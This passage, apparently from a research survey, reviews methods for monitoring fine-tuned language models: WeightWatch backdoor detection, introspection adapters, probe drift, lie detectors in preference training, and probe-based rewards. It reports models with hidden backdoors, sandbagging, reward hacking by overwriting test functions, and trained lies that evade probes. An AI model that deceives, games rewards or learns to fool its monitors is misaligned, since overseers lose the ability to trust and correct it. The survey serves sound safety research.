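Each part multiplies the input's component along v by its strength σ and adds the result to the output along u. Suppose a single part has σ = 4, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), and the base model's output is (3, 1). An input of (0, 1) has no component along v, so the output stays at (3, 1). An input of (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v, so the output moves 4 × 2 = 8 along u, to (3, 9). This raises the cosine between the output and u from 0.32 to 0.95.

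WeightWatch tracks these cosines for the 20 largest parts of two matrices in each layer, which makes 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosines on ordinary traffic. It flags a prompt if any token's cosine falls outside the range, then widens the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. Among n similar prompts, the newest has a 1/n chance of having the highest value for a given direction and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, its chance of causing a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate may be lower because one prompt can have the highest or lowest value in several directions at once.

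The main tests used models with backdoors that switched off their refusals. The table shows how often WeightWatch flagged a triggered exchange by the end of the reply.

| How the backdoor got into the model | Models | Triggered exchanges flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 5 | 100% for four models, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 45 | 93.3–100%, averaged by trigger type | 0.56–0.60% |
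| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 5 | 99.8% on average | 0.70% |

The paper's headline range of 93% to 100% leaves out one model, which had a rate of 66.7%. That model's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary chats used to set the normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan think this explains the low rate, and the rate was much higher in a rerun with other trigger words.

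Results varied more on models trained to forget particular knowledge, a process called unlearning. WeightWatch flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of exchanges about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to forget those subjects.

WeightWatch is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving one beforehand. When someone uses a secret trigger on a live service, that prompt can stand out from all the earlier ones. An auditor who runs a million ordinary conversations through the model will find nothing if none contains the trigger, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. A hosted provider has both sets of weights and sees the live traffic, so it could use the method for either purpose.

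The alarm also shows only that a prompt is unusual. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to popular open models, they found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. An honest customer's speciality could stand out in the same way. The tests measured false alarms on general chats and a multiple-choice exam, so the rate might be different for a law firm or a chemistry laboratory.

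### Introspection adapters

After WeightWatch flags a prompt, someone still has to work out what the fine-tuning did. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, developed a way to make the fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour.

The researchers made hundreds of versions of a base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with known behaviours. One version added mistakes when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks. They trained each version with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The full collection had 682 models in eight categories, though most of the main tests used an adapter trained on six of the categories.

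The introspection adapter is one further set of LoRA weights, shared by all these models. Training minimises

loss = −average of log p(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

where M is the base model, Δᵢ is the fixed change that planted behaviour i, and A is the adapter, the only part that training alters. The prompt x asks about unusual behaviour, and y is the correct description in the first person. Many models get similar questions but need different answers, so the adapter can't do well by producing one stock reply. In a second stage, Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

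An auditor then attaches the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and asks the same kind of questions. A follow-up paper, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), writes the new model's weights as θ₀ + τ, where θ₀ is the base model and τ is the change from fine-tuning. The adapter's task is to describe τ in words. This setup assumes that all the fine-tuned models share the same θ₀, so an auditor needs to know which base model the customer used and have an adapter for it.

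Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as quietly promoting one country's interests, and not to admit them when questioned. An AI investigator with the adapter made ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Even when one guess was right, someone might still have to rule out the other nine.

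Another test imitated a malicious customer of a hosted service. Nine models behaved normally in plain text but answered harmful requests written in a cipher. A provider reading the training data would have seen only harmless or encrypted examples. A separate language model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included a correct one in 57.8% of runs. For seven of the nine models, at least one of five runs succeeded. The reports described the models' tendency to comply with harmful requests but didn't mention the cipher.

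The adapter also gave some evidence of sandbagging, or deliberately hiding an ability, in two models from a UK AI Security Institute exercise. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their replies claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. The details in those replies were usually wrong and often resembled examples from the adapter's training.

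A single such reply is weak evidence. If one model in 100 sandbags and these rates apply, one claim of sandbagging raises the probability from 1% to about 2%:

0.01 × 0.330 / (0.01 × 0.330 + 0.99 × 0.158) ≈ 0.02

Comparing rates over many replies would help only if the auditor knows the normal rate for a harmless model. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter model as a control, so the 15.8% comes from models with other hidden behaviours, and nobody yet knows how often the adapter would wrongly flag an honest customer's model. They also say that the adapter often produces false reports of behaviours from its training set, especially when they attach it to the base model.

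Training the adapter on more harmless models might make it invent fewer behaviours, but it could also make it miss more real ones. In one comparison, adding a category of harmless behaviours to its training cut the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%.

Anyone with the weights and an adapter for the right base model can run the check, so both a hosted provider and an outside auditor could use it. The cipher test is most relevant to the provider, which could train its own adapter and keep it secret. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapter, so a customer preparing for an outside audit could have a copy. Other researchers have fine-tuned models specifically to evade monitors. A customer who controls the training objective could do the same, so detection rates for models trained without that aim may not hold.

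### When honest training breaks a monitor

Duan studied routine model updates and counted a probe as unusable if its AUROC fell below 0.70. Fine-tuning pushed 13.75% of probes below that threshold, but only storing the weights at lower precision did not do so in any of the 840 cases.

A provider can often repair such a probe without new labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix R that maps each new activation h′ close to the old one, h. The old probe then scores R·h′.

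In the earlier example of drift, the update moved deceptive answers from (3, 1) to (1, 1) and honest ones from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0) moves both back. The old probe, which uses only the first number and has a threshold of 2, again scores deceptive answers 3 and honest ones 1. Such repairs succeeded in all 111 cases where Duan judged that a probe needed one. The standard was fairly lenient, since a repair counted as a success if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

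AUROC can also stay high while the false alarm rate changes sharply. If an update adds 2 to every score, the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on public model updates in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left it unchanged after the update. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Across the 18 main comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

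A provider that has kept some harmless prompts can easily correct the false alarm rate by setting a new threshold on them. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, this brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realigning the activations was not enough. With one common way of fitting the matrix, the rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases that Shire and Kim tested. A provider that uses Duan's repair should therefore reset the threshold as well.

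Some probes still work after much heavier training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes for harmful requests on four base models and their successors, which had been trained either as chat models or on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

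A probe can still work after a turn like this because its score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w. In a simple model where the turn is the only change, the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 87% for a 30° turn. On the successors trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the angles.

The probes' threshold was again less reliable than their ranking. At the original threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the successors trained on written reasoning.

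These results are more consistent with Duan's than they first appear. Duan's most stable probe also used XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The least stable probe was the one for private information, and some of Duan's fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled such information. Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning may depend as much on what it detects and whether the customer's data covers the same subject as on the amount of training.

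Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the words of a prompt can show how much the probe still adds. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied an old probe to models whose safety training had been damaged by fine-tuning on a few examples. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, against 0.813 for a word-based classifier. At the low end, the probe was only slightly better than the word-based classifier, which fine-tuning doesn't affect because it doesn't use the model.

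If a customer is honest, the provider may only need to repair the probe and set a new threshold. But neither repair requires a prompt with a hidden trigger, so a dishonest customer's model could pass the same checks with its backdoor intact. A provider that can't tell whether a customer is honest needs to search for hidden behaviour as well as repair the monitor.

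## Training with a lie detector: pressure from the developer

A developer can accidentally train a model to get past a monitor. This can happen whenever a lie that the monitor misses scores higher than an honest answer.

### When lying pays

Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point and a lie earns 1.5, because the people rating the answers like it better. If a lie detector catches the lie, the developer deducts 2. With a detection rate of d, a lie earns on average

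1.5 − 2d

This is more than 1 only if d is below 0.25, so a detector that catches more than a quarter of lies should make honesty the better choice.

The detection rate d depends on which lies the model tells, and training can change which ones it tells. Suppose the detector catches 90% of lies overall but only 10% of one particular kind. The average lie earns 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, but a lie of that kind earns 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A model that learns to tell only that kind will do better than an honest one, even though the detector is still just as accurate on the lies its builders used to test it.

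### Three routes from the monitor to the weights

A developer can include a probe's score in the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, or use the score as a reward. It can also leave the score out of training and keep only the models that the probe doesn't flag.

With the score in the loss, training minimises

loss = task loss + λ(w·h + b)

where λ sets how much the probe counts. Training then follows the probe's gradient directly. In the earlier two-number example, each step would push the first number down, which could move a deceptive answer from (3, 1) to (1, 1) without changing a word of it.

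A reward acts less directly. The model writes an answer y, the answer receives a reward R(y), and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the standard formula, called the policy gradient:

∇J = average of R(y) · ∇log p(y)

Here J is the average reward and p(y) is the probability that the model writes y. The term ∇log p(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely, and the reward only multiplies it. If the reward comes from a probe on the same model, the exact gradient has a second term, the average of ∇R(y), which measures how changing the weights would change the same answer's score. Policy-gradient training leaves that term out and treats each reward as a fixed number. Training therefore makes the answers the model writes more likely when they earn higher rewards. The activations behind a given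 answer may still shift as the weights change, but no gradient pushes them towards a low probe score.

A common version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table applies this to four answers, using the payoffs above. The group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.75.

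| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.33 |
| Honest | 1 | 0.33 |
| Lie the detector misses | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Lie the detector catches | −0.5 | −1.67 |

Together, the two lies push the model towards honesty, since their advantages, 1.00 and −1.67, have a negative sum. But training reinforces the missed lie more than any other answer. If the missed lie differs from the caught one in some way that the model can repeat, training can make the missed kind more common and the caught kind rarer. Once the model has stopped telling the kind that the detector catches, a group might contain three honest answers and one missed lie. The lie's advantage is then 1.73 and each honest answer's is −0.58, so training pushes the model away from honesty.

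Developers disagree about whether to use probe scores as a reward in training. Models learned to evade the monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), but *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reported a better outcome.

Selection by staff involves no gradient from the detector and no reward. An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines a developer whose training ideas produce a misaligned model 90% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If it discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned is

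0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The developer could instead penalise failure during training. If a small change in the weights is enough to pass, the post argues that the chance of misalignment probably stays at 10%, because models that would have failed the test become misaligned models that pass it. Discarding models that fail doesn't train any model to evade the test, but any misaligned models that remain have passed it undetected.

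Discarding models that fail the test is also expensive. In this example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would train between five and six on average to get one that does. The approach also depends on having a decent test and some good ideas for training aligned models. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

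*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, objects that training runs are not independent draws. The same people usually come up with all the ideas, so each failure is evidence that their other ideas are bad too, and a pass after many failures should count for less than a pass on the first attempt. The reply also argues that discarding models that fail the test is not always better than training on it. If training on the test made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it gets by discarding. Whether training on a real test would have that effect is an empirical question.

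In practice, staff also use the results of earlier runs to decide what to try next. The more they do this, the more selection resembles training, and a monitor can gradually become less useful as an independent check even if it is never part of the loss or reward. According to the original post, developers can overfit to a test in this way, but this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly.

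### Pressure by mistake

Developers can also create this pressure without knowing it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

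These errors involved written reasoning, and nothing suggests that an activation probe's score leaked into the reward. But they show that a signal can enter training even when the developer means to keep it out. Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have revealed the larger error. It also suggests altering only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes.

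A developer could check for a leaked probe score in the same way. But the check would fail if the probe had influenced the data used to build the reward, because changing the score during training would then not affect the reward.

### A detector that only helps with labelling

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a detector with this kind of indirect influence. Developers often train models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a hurried rater may prefer a convincing lie to an awkward truth. Careful raters would notice the lie but cost more. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) estimates that checking a long coding session for deception could cost thousands of dollars.

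The two researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, therefore used a lie detector to choose which answers went to a careful rater. They call this method SOLiD, short for scalable oversight via lie detectors. A company could do something equivalent, without thinking of it as training against a monitor, just by giving its raters an alarm that goes off when a probe flags a possible lie.

A lie detector can save many careful checks. In Cundy and Gleave's example, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector built from 300 known lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. Building and using this detector takes 18,000 careful checks. The same number of checks spread at random would catch only 15% of lies. In the study, an undetected lie earns 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. With random checks, a lie would therefore earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average,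 more than a truthful answer. (The paper prints 1.475, which leads to the same conclusion.) With the detector, a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.8 = −0.4 on average, provided the model doesn't adapt.

To find out whether models adapt, the researchers built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 artificial conversations. Each has background facts, a question from a user, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer admits the error and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

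The experiment had four stages.

1. The researchers trained a linear probe on 5% of the conversations. It read the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, at the middle layer and the last token of each answer. Its AUROC was 0.993.
2. They used the probe to label another 90% of the conversations. A simulated rater chose between the two answers in each, with probabilities that depended on the payoffs.
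3. They trained copies of the model on these choices, with either GRPO or a method called DPO. They repeated this with different detector thresholds, and so with different true positive rates.
4. They had each trained model answer questions from the remaining 5%, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were deceptive. It agreed with human judgements 91% of the time.

The rater's choices followed a standard formula:

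P(choose the lie) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

A lie beats the truth in 73% of pairs when it goes undetected and in 12% when it is detected. The 12% figure comes from the formula, but the paper gives 5%.

The detector affected only these labels. It was a probe that always read the original model's activations, even when scoring answers from a newly trained model. A trained model could therefore lower its score only by writing answers that the probe scored as more honest, not by changing how it represented deception internally.

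### GRPO and DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the labelled pairs themselves. It makes the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was in the starting model. The model generates no answers during this training, so it learns only from the truths and lies in the dataset.

GRPO needs a reward for answers that the model writes itself, so the researchers first trained a reward model on the labelled pairs to predict which answers the rater would prefer. The main model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO reinforced those that the reward model scored above the rest. If undetected lies shared a feature, the reward model could learn to give answers with that feature high scores, and the main model could find the feature by trial and error.

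With GRPO, the deception rate exceeded 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70%. The exact turning point is uncertain because different passages of the paper put it at about 60%, 70% and 75%. With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% at true positive rates the researchers consider realistic. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), it never exceeded 65%, even with the weakest detectors.

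The table compares how often three of the trained models lied with how often the rater preferred the lie. The formula above gives the second rate.

| Method | Detector's true positive rate | Pairs in which the rater preferred the lie | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The rater using the 57% detector preferred the truth in most pairs, but the model trained on those choices lied 93% of the time. A model that copied the rater's overall preference would have lied 38% of the time.

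The rewards also show that the model did well by lying because it had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. At a detection rate of d, a lie earns 2 − 3d on average, which is more than 1 only if d is below a third. At 57%, the average is 0.29, so lying at random would have been a poor strategy. When Cundy and Gleave evaluated models with the same threshold they had used for labelling, the GRPO models' lies almost always went undetected.

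DPO models lied more often as the detector got worse, but roughly in line with the rater's preferences. The researchers think DPO gives a model too little information to learn which lies succeed, because it trains on only one pair of answers per question, whereas GRPO compares several of the model's own answers.

A better detector helps partly because it leaves fewer undetected lies to learn from. This protection might weaken as reward models improve. When the researchers gave a reward model the true payoffs instead of the rater's noisy choices, GRPO needed a detector with a true positive rate of about 75% to produce an honest model, compared with 60% for the ordinary reward model.

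Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the alarm threshold but still well above honest answers. A lower threshold could have caught them, but with more false alarms.

### Keeping the model near its starting point

Developers who train with GRPO usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. Cundy and Gleave had it maximise

reward − β × KL

where KL measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers differ from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps it closer.

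With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the penalty β from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from as much as 95% to as little as 25%. When the penalty was weak, almost all of the models' answers were lies that the detector missed, and at the weakest penalties the answers became repetitive and formulaic. The penalty had much less effect with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

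A simplified calculation shows why β can matter so much. When a model chooses between the truth and an undetected lie, the best trade-off between reward and KL multiplies the starting model's odds of lying by exp(difference in reward / β). In this experiment, the undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth. If the starting model would lie 5% of the time, β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7, and the trained model lies 28% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the trained model lies almost always. A real reward model uses a different scale and makes mistakes, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect.

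The penalty encourages honesty only because the starting model is fairly honest. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, often when the background facts described the assistant as compromised or when the lie was trivial. The researchers then produced the starting model by briefly training Llama on the answers the rater had chosen, and it still didn't lie at a high rate. A strong penalty would likewise keep a deceptive starting model deceptive.

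Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, a strong KL penalty, a held-out monitor, and methods such as DPO that don't let the model explore. But DPO usually produces less capable models than methods that let the model explore, and developers of reasoning models have been using weaker KL penalties. A developer may therefore have good commercial reasons to do the opposite of what the study recommends.

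### Larger models and less convenient data

The same group later tested the method on more models, from the Llama family, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*). They adjusted the penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point, a KL divergence of 0.15. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception made up 34% of the smallest model's answers and 14% of the largest model's.

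The larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, and this more than made up for their stronger incentive to lie at true positive rates of 80% or less, where the larger reward models were better at scoring undetected lies above honest answers. In most comparisons, the starting model's deception rate mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also checked whether using the original model's activations had distorted the results. When they retrained the probe on the trained model's activations, the rates of undetected deception changed by no more than the normal variation between runs.

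A cheaper version of the method rejects every answer the detector flags, without having a careful rater check it. False alarms then penalise honest answers, so the model can gain by evading the detector even when it tells the truth. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests of this version, deception rose again when the detector's true positive rate went above 90%, though one run may have caused most of the rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such problem, even in a test where the detector wrongly flagged up to about half of honest answers.

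False alarms were also the main difficulty when the detector's training data differed from the data it had to label. Detectors trained on a different set of lies kept undetected deception about as low as the original detectors did, but for Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of honest answers when set to catch 90% of lies. Under the original method, each false alarm leads to an unnecessary check by a careful rater, which reduces the saving that made the detector attractive.

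Both studies made deception unusually easy to reward. Every pair contained one truth and one lie, and the simulated rater preferred undetected lies by a fixed margin. Real pairs often contain two honest answers of different quality, and real raters sometimes prefer the truth even without help. The experiments therefore show that training can produce undetected lies when it rewards them, but they don't estimate how often commercial training does so. The developer needn't reward evasion directly, since the GRPO models learned it from a reward model trained on the rater's choices without the detector's scores.

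The lies were also simple, because they always contradicted background facts in the conversation. A model that lies about something only it knows would be harder for a rater to catch. Neither study tested models that reason at length before they answer. Developers increasingly train such models on tasks where a program can check the result, so they rely less on preferences between pairs of answers.

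## Probes as a training reward: experiments and the dispute over them

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it can't check whether a biography is accurate or a reply is sincere. If a model represents such a property internally, a probe can score it with little compute. Some researchers have therefore used probe scores in training, hoping to improve the model.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for correcting its own false claims. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used probes to make a model's replies less toxic. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong (2025) penalised a model when a probe flagged cheating on programming problems. A larger follow-up by Wong and two colleagues, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, got worse results from a similar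 penalty.

These experiments differ in whether training could follow the probe's gradient, and in whether the model could earn a good score honestly.

| Experiment | What training favoured | Gradients through the probe? | Honest way to score well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | Corrections and retractions that a probe rated highly | No | Yes, since the model could always admit a mistake |
| Toxic replies, preference training | The reply with the lowest probe score out of five | No | Yes, if one of the five was harmless |
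| Toxic comments, supervised training | Predicting toxic text while keeping the probe's score low | Yes | Hardly, because the two aims conflict |
| Programming problems | Passing tests without setting off the probe | No | Only on problems the model could solve |

### Correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that builds tools for examining models' internals. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to check the model's claims, and trained four probes to predict Gemini's verdicts.

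While the model writes a long answer, one probe marks out each checkable claim and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false. If that chance is high, the model receives a separate prompt in which it can maintain, retract or correct the claim. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original model judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. Admitting a mistake is easier than finding the right answer, so the researchers also steered training towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

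As in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the trained model could raise its score only by writing different text.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. About 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from correcting or retracting false claims. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections and retractions while the model was writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also sampled 32 candidate interventions for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick one.

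Training therefore accounts for only part of the headline figure. The trained system reduced hallucinations by 31% without inserted corrections, and the untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the probes and inserted corrections. The model itself doesn't seem to have improved by becoming more cautious, because its answers averaged 63.4 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 before training.

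Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. When the researchers drew 256 candidate interventions from the original model, choosing among them with the probes also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's own written ratings.

After training, the reward probes picked equally good interventions whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. This is a weak test of whether training damages probes, because the reward never depended on the trained model's activations and the comparison used a single training run. Gemini's checks found fewer false claims, which is stronger evidence against evasion. But Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so text that fooled Gemini could have earned a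 high reward and then counted as a success. The researchers audited samples by hand for such errors. They think the behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probes, but accept that longer training might change this.

### Reducing toxic text

Wehner and Fritz asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to reply to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers trained a linear probe on 500 labelled replies to predict the classifier's labels.

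In their first experiment, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they built a second set of pairs with the text classifier and a third with the average score of ten probes. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

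| Who picked the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Probes worked better on the models that probes had helped to train. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell preferred from rejected replies helped preserve the representations that the probe uses. But that would apply whichever tool chose the pairs, because DPO learns from the pairs of texts and never receives a probe score. Any real difference must come from which texts the tools selected. The difference could also be chance. The experiment had one run per condition and measured toxicity on 100 replies, so 11% and 14% differ by three replies.

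In the second experiment, the model learned to predict toxic comments directly, and the loss included the probe's estimate of toxicity, multiplied by a weight λ. A developer might do this to train a model on unfiltered web text without the model picking up its tone. Ordinary training raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and training with the probe penalty raised it to 35%, again a difference of three replies. In a separate comparison of ways to combine ten probes, increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 did not steadily improve the results.

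Training through a single probe lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. Probes kept out of training lost less (0.947 compared with 0.957), and newly trained probes did better (0.973 compared with 0.958). The activations still carried the information, even though training optimized directly against the probe. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the probe outputs together, in which case a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

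Ten probes trained on separate samples of the comments had weight vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, so many different directions can apparently separate toxic from harmless text. Training a model to lower its activations along one direction may therefore leave others that a probe can still use. However, researchers can see toxicity by reading the text, and they would have no equally easy way to check what training had done to a model that deceives well.

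### Penalising cheating on programming problems

A model hacks its reward when it scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wong built a simple case with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 992 programming problems. Passing the tests earned 3 points and using the right format earned 0.5, but the model's code could replace the function that ran the tests. In every training run without a monitor, the model learned to do this within about 100 steps, and the trained models cheated on 79% of test problems.

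Wong then deducted 3 points from the reward whenever a probe flagged an answer as cheating. The probe affected training only through the reward, so no gradient passed through the probe. The model did not learn to cheat in any of the three runs, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With screening, which instead drops flagged answers from training, the model learned to cheat in one run out of three.

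A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time also let one run in three cheat. The payoffs help explain why. A caught cheat keeps only the 0.5 for format and an uncaught one earns 3.5, so cheating earns on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 for format and 3 for each success, minus the 3-point penalty for a false alarm one time in ten:

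0.5 + 3s − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3s

Honesty gets a higher average reward than cheating only if the success rate, s, is above 20%, and the model began at about 20% on these problems. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so the model learns to cheat from the problems it can never solve. Raising the penalty to 4 points would help, because cheating would then get −0.1 on average, but false alarms would also take more points from honest answers.

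The follow-up tested the other remedy, rewarding honest solutions more often. It used easier problems, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Even with no monitor, the share of runs that learned to cheat fell from 100% to 60%.

Its main result was less encouraging, as most runs learned to cheat despite the penalty. Wong and colleagues used ten runs per setting, trained for 400 steps instead of 200, and built their standard probe from material outside the programming task. The models first produced cheating answers that the probe had never been able to recognise. Their activations shifted later, after cheating had become common. The researchers showed this by comparing the probe's scores on the original and trained models' activations for the same text.

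A model's representations can therefore shift even when training leaves out the probe's gradient. But when the researchers screened out flagged answers instead of penalising them, the probe's scores did not shift. In some of these runs, the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed.

Differences between the probes may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. Wong trained the first study's probe on cheating answers to the same kind of problem. The follow-up also tried this, using a probe built from three unmonitored runs. When the researchers repeated those runs, the probe suppressed cheating and its scores did not shift. It also suppressed cheating in seven new runs with the same problems in a different order, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.24 for the standard probe.

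A developer looking only at behaviour in those seven runs would have seen a success and might have kept using a probe that no longer worked as well. Wong's first study reports no test of the probes after training, so the same could have happened there.

Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often, but at the highest setting 40% of runs collapsed and produced almost no correct answers. Simulated monitors with random errors did better than real ones of the same accuracy, probably because random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn.

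Two more tasks gave mixed results. In a medical chat task, the reward partly favoured agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Screening with a lower threshold and easier questions cut such agreement by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without this flaw in the reward. In a biography task, the reward counted detail twice as much as correctness, and models learned to invent facts. The improved probe method reduced this by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of answers with invented facts in its own training data, but about 30% of those that emerged while the models were being trained.

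Prasad and colleagues also used probes to reduce invented facts and had much more success. They did not reward extra detail, and the model could earn points by retracting uncertain claims. In the biography task, by contrast, the rest of the reward encouraged invention, and the probe's contribution had to outweigh that incentive.

### The most forbidden technique

In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the best-known version of the objection to this work. He called training on interpretability tools, which are used to study what happens inside a model, "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers should train only on what a model produces, never on how it produced it or on the tools that reveal how. Developers need those tools to learn whether a model is misbehaving, and he expects training on them to teach the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in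 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect.

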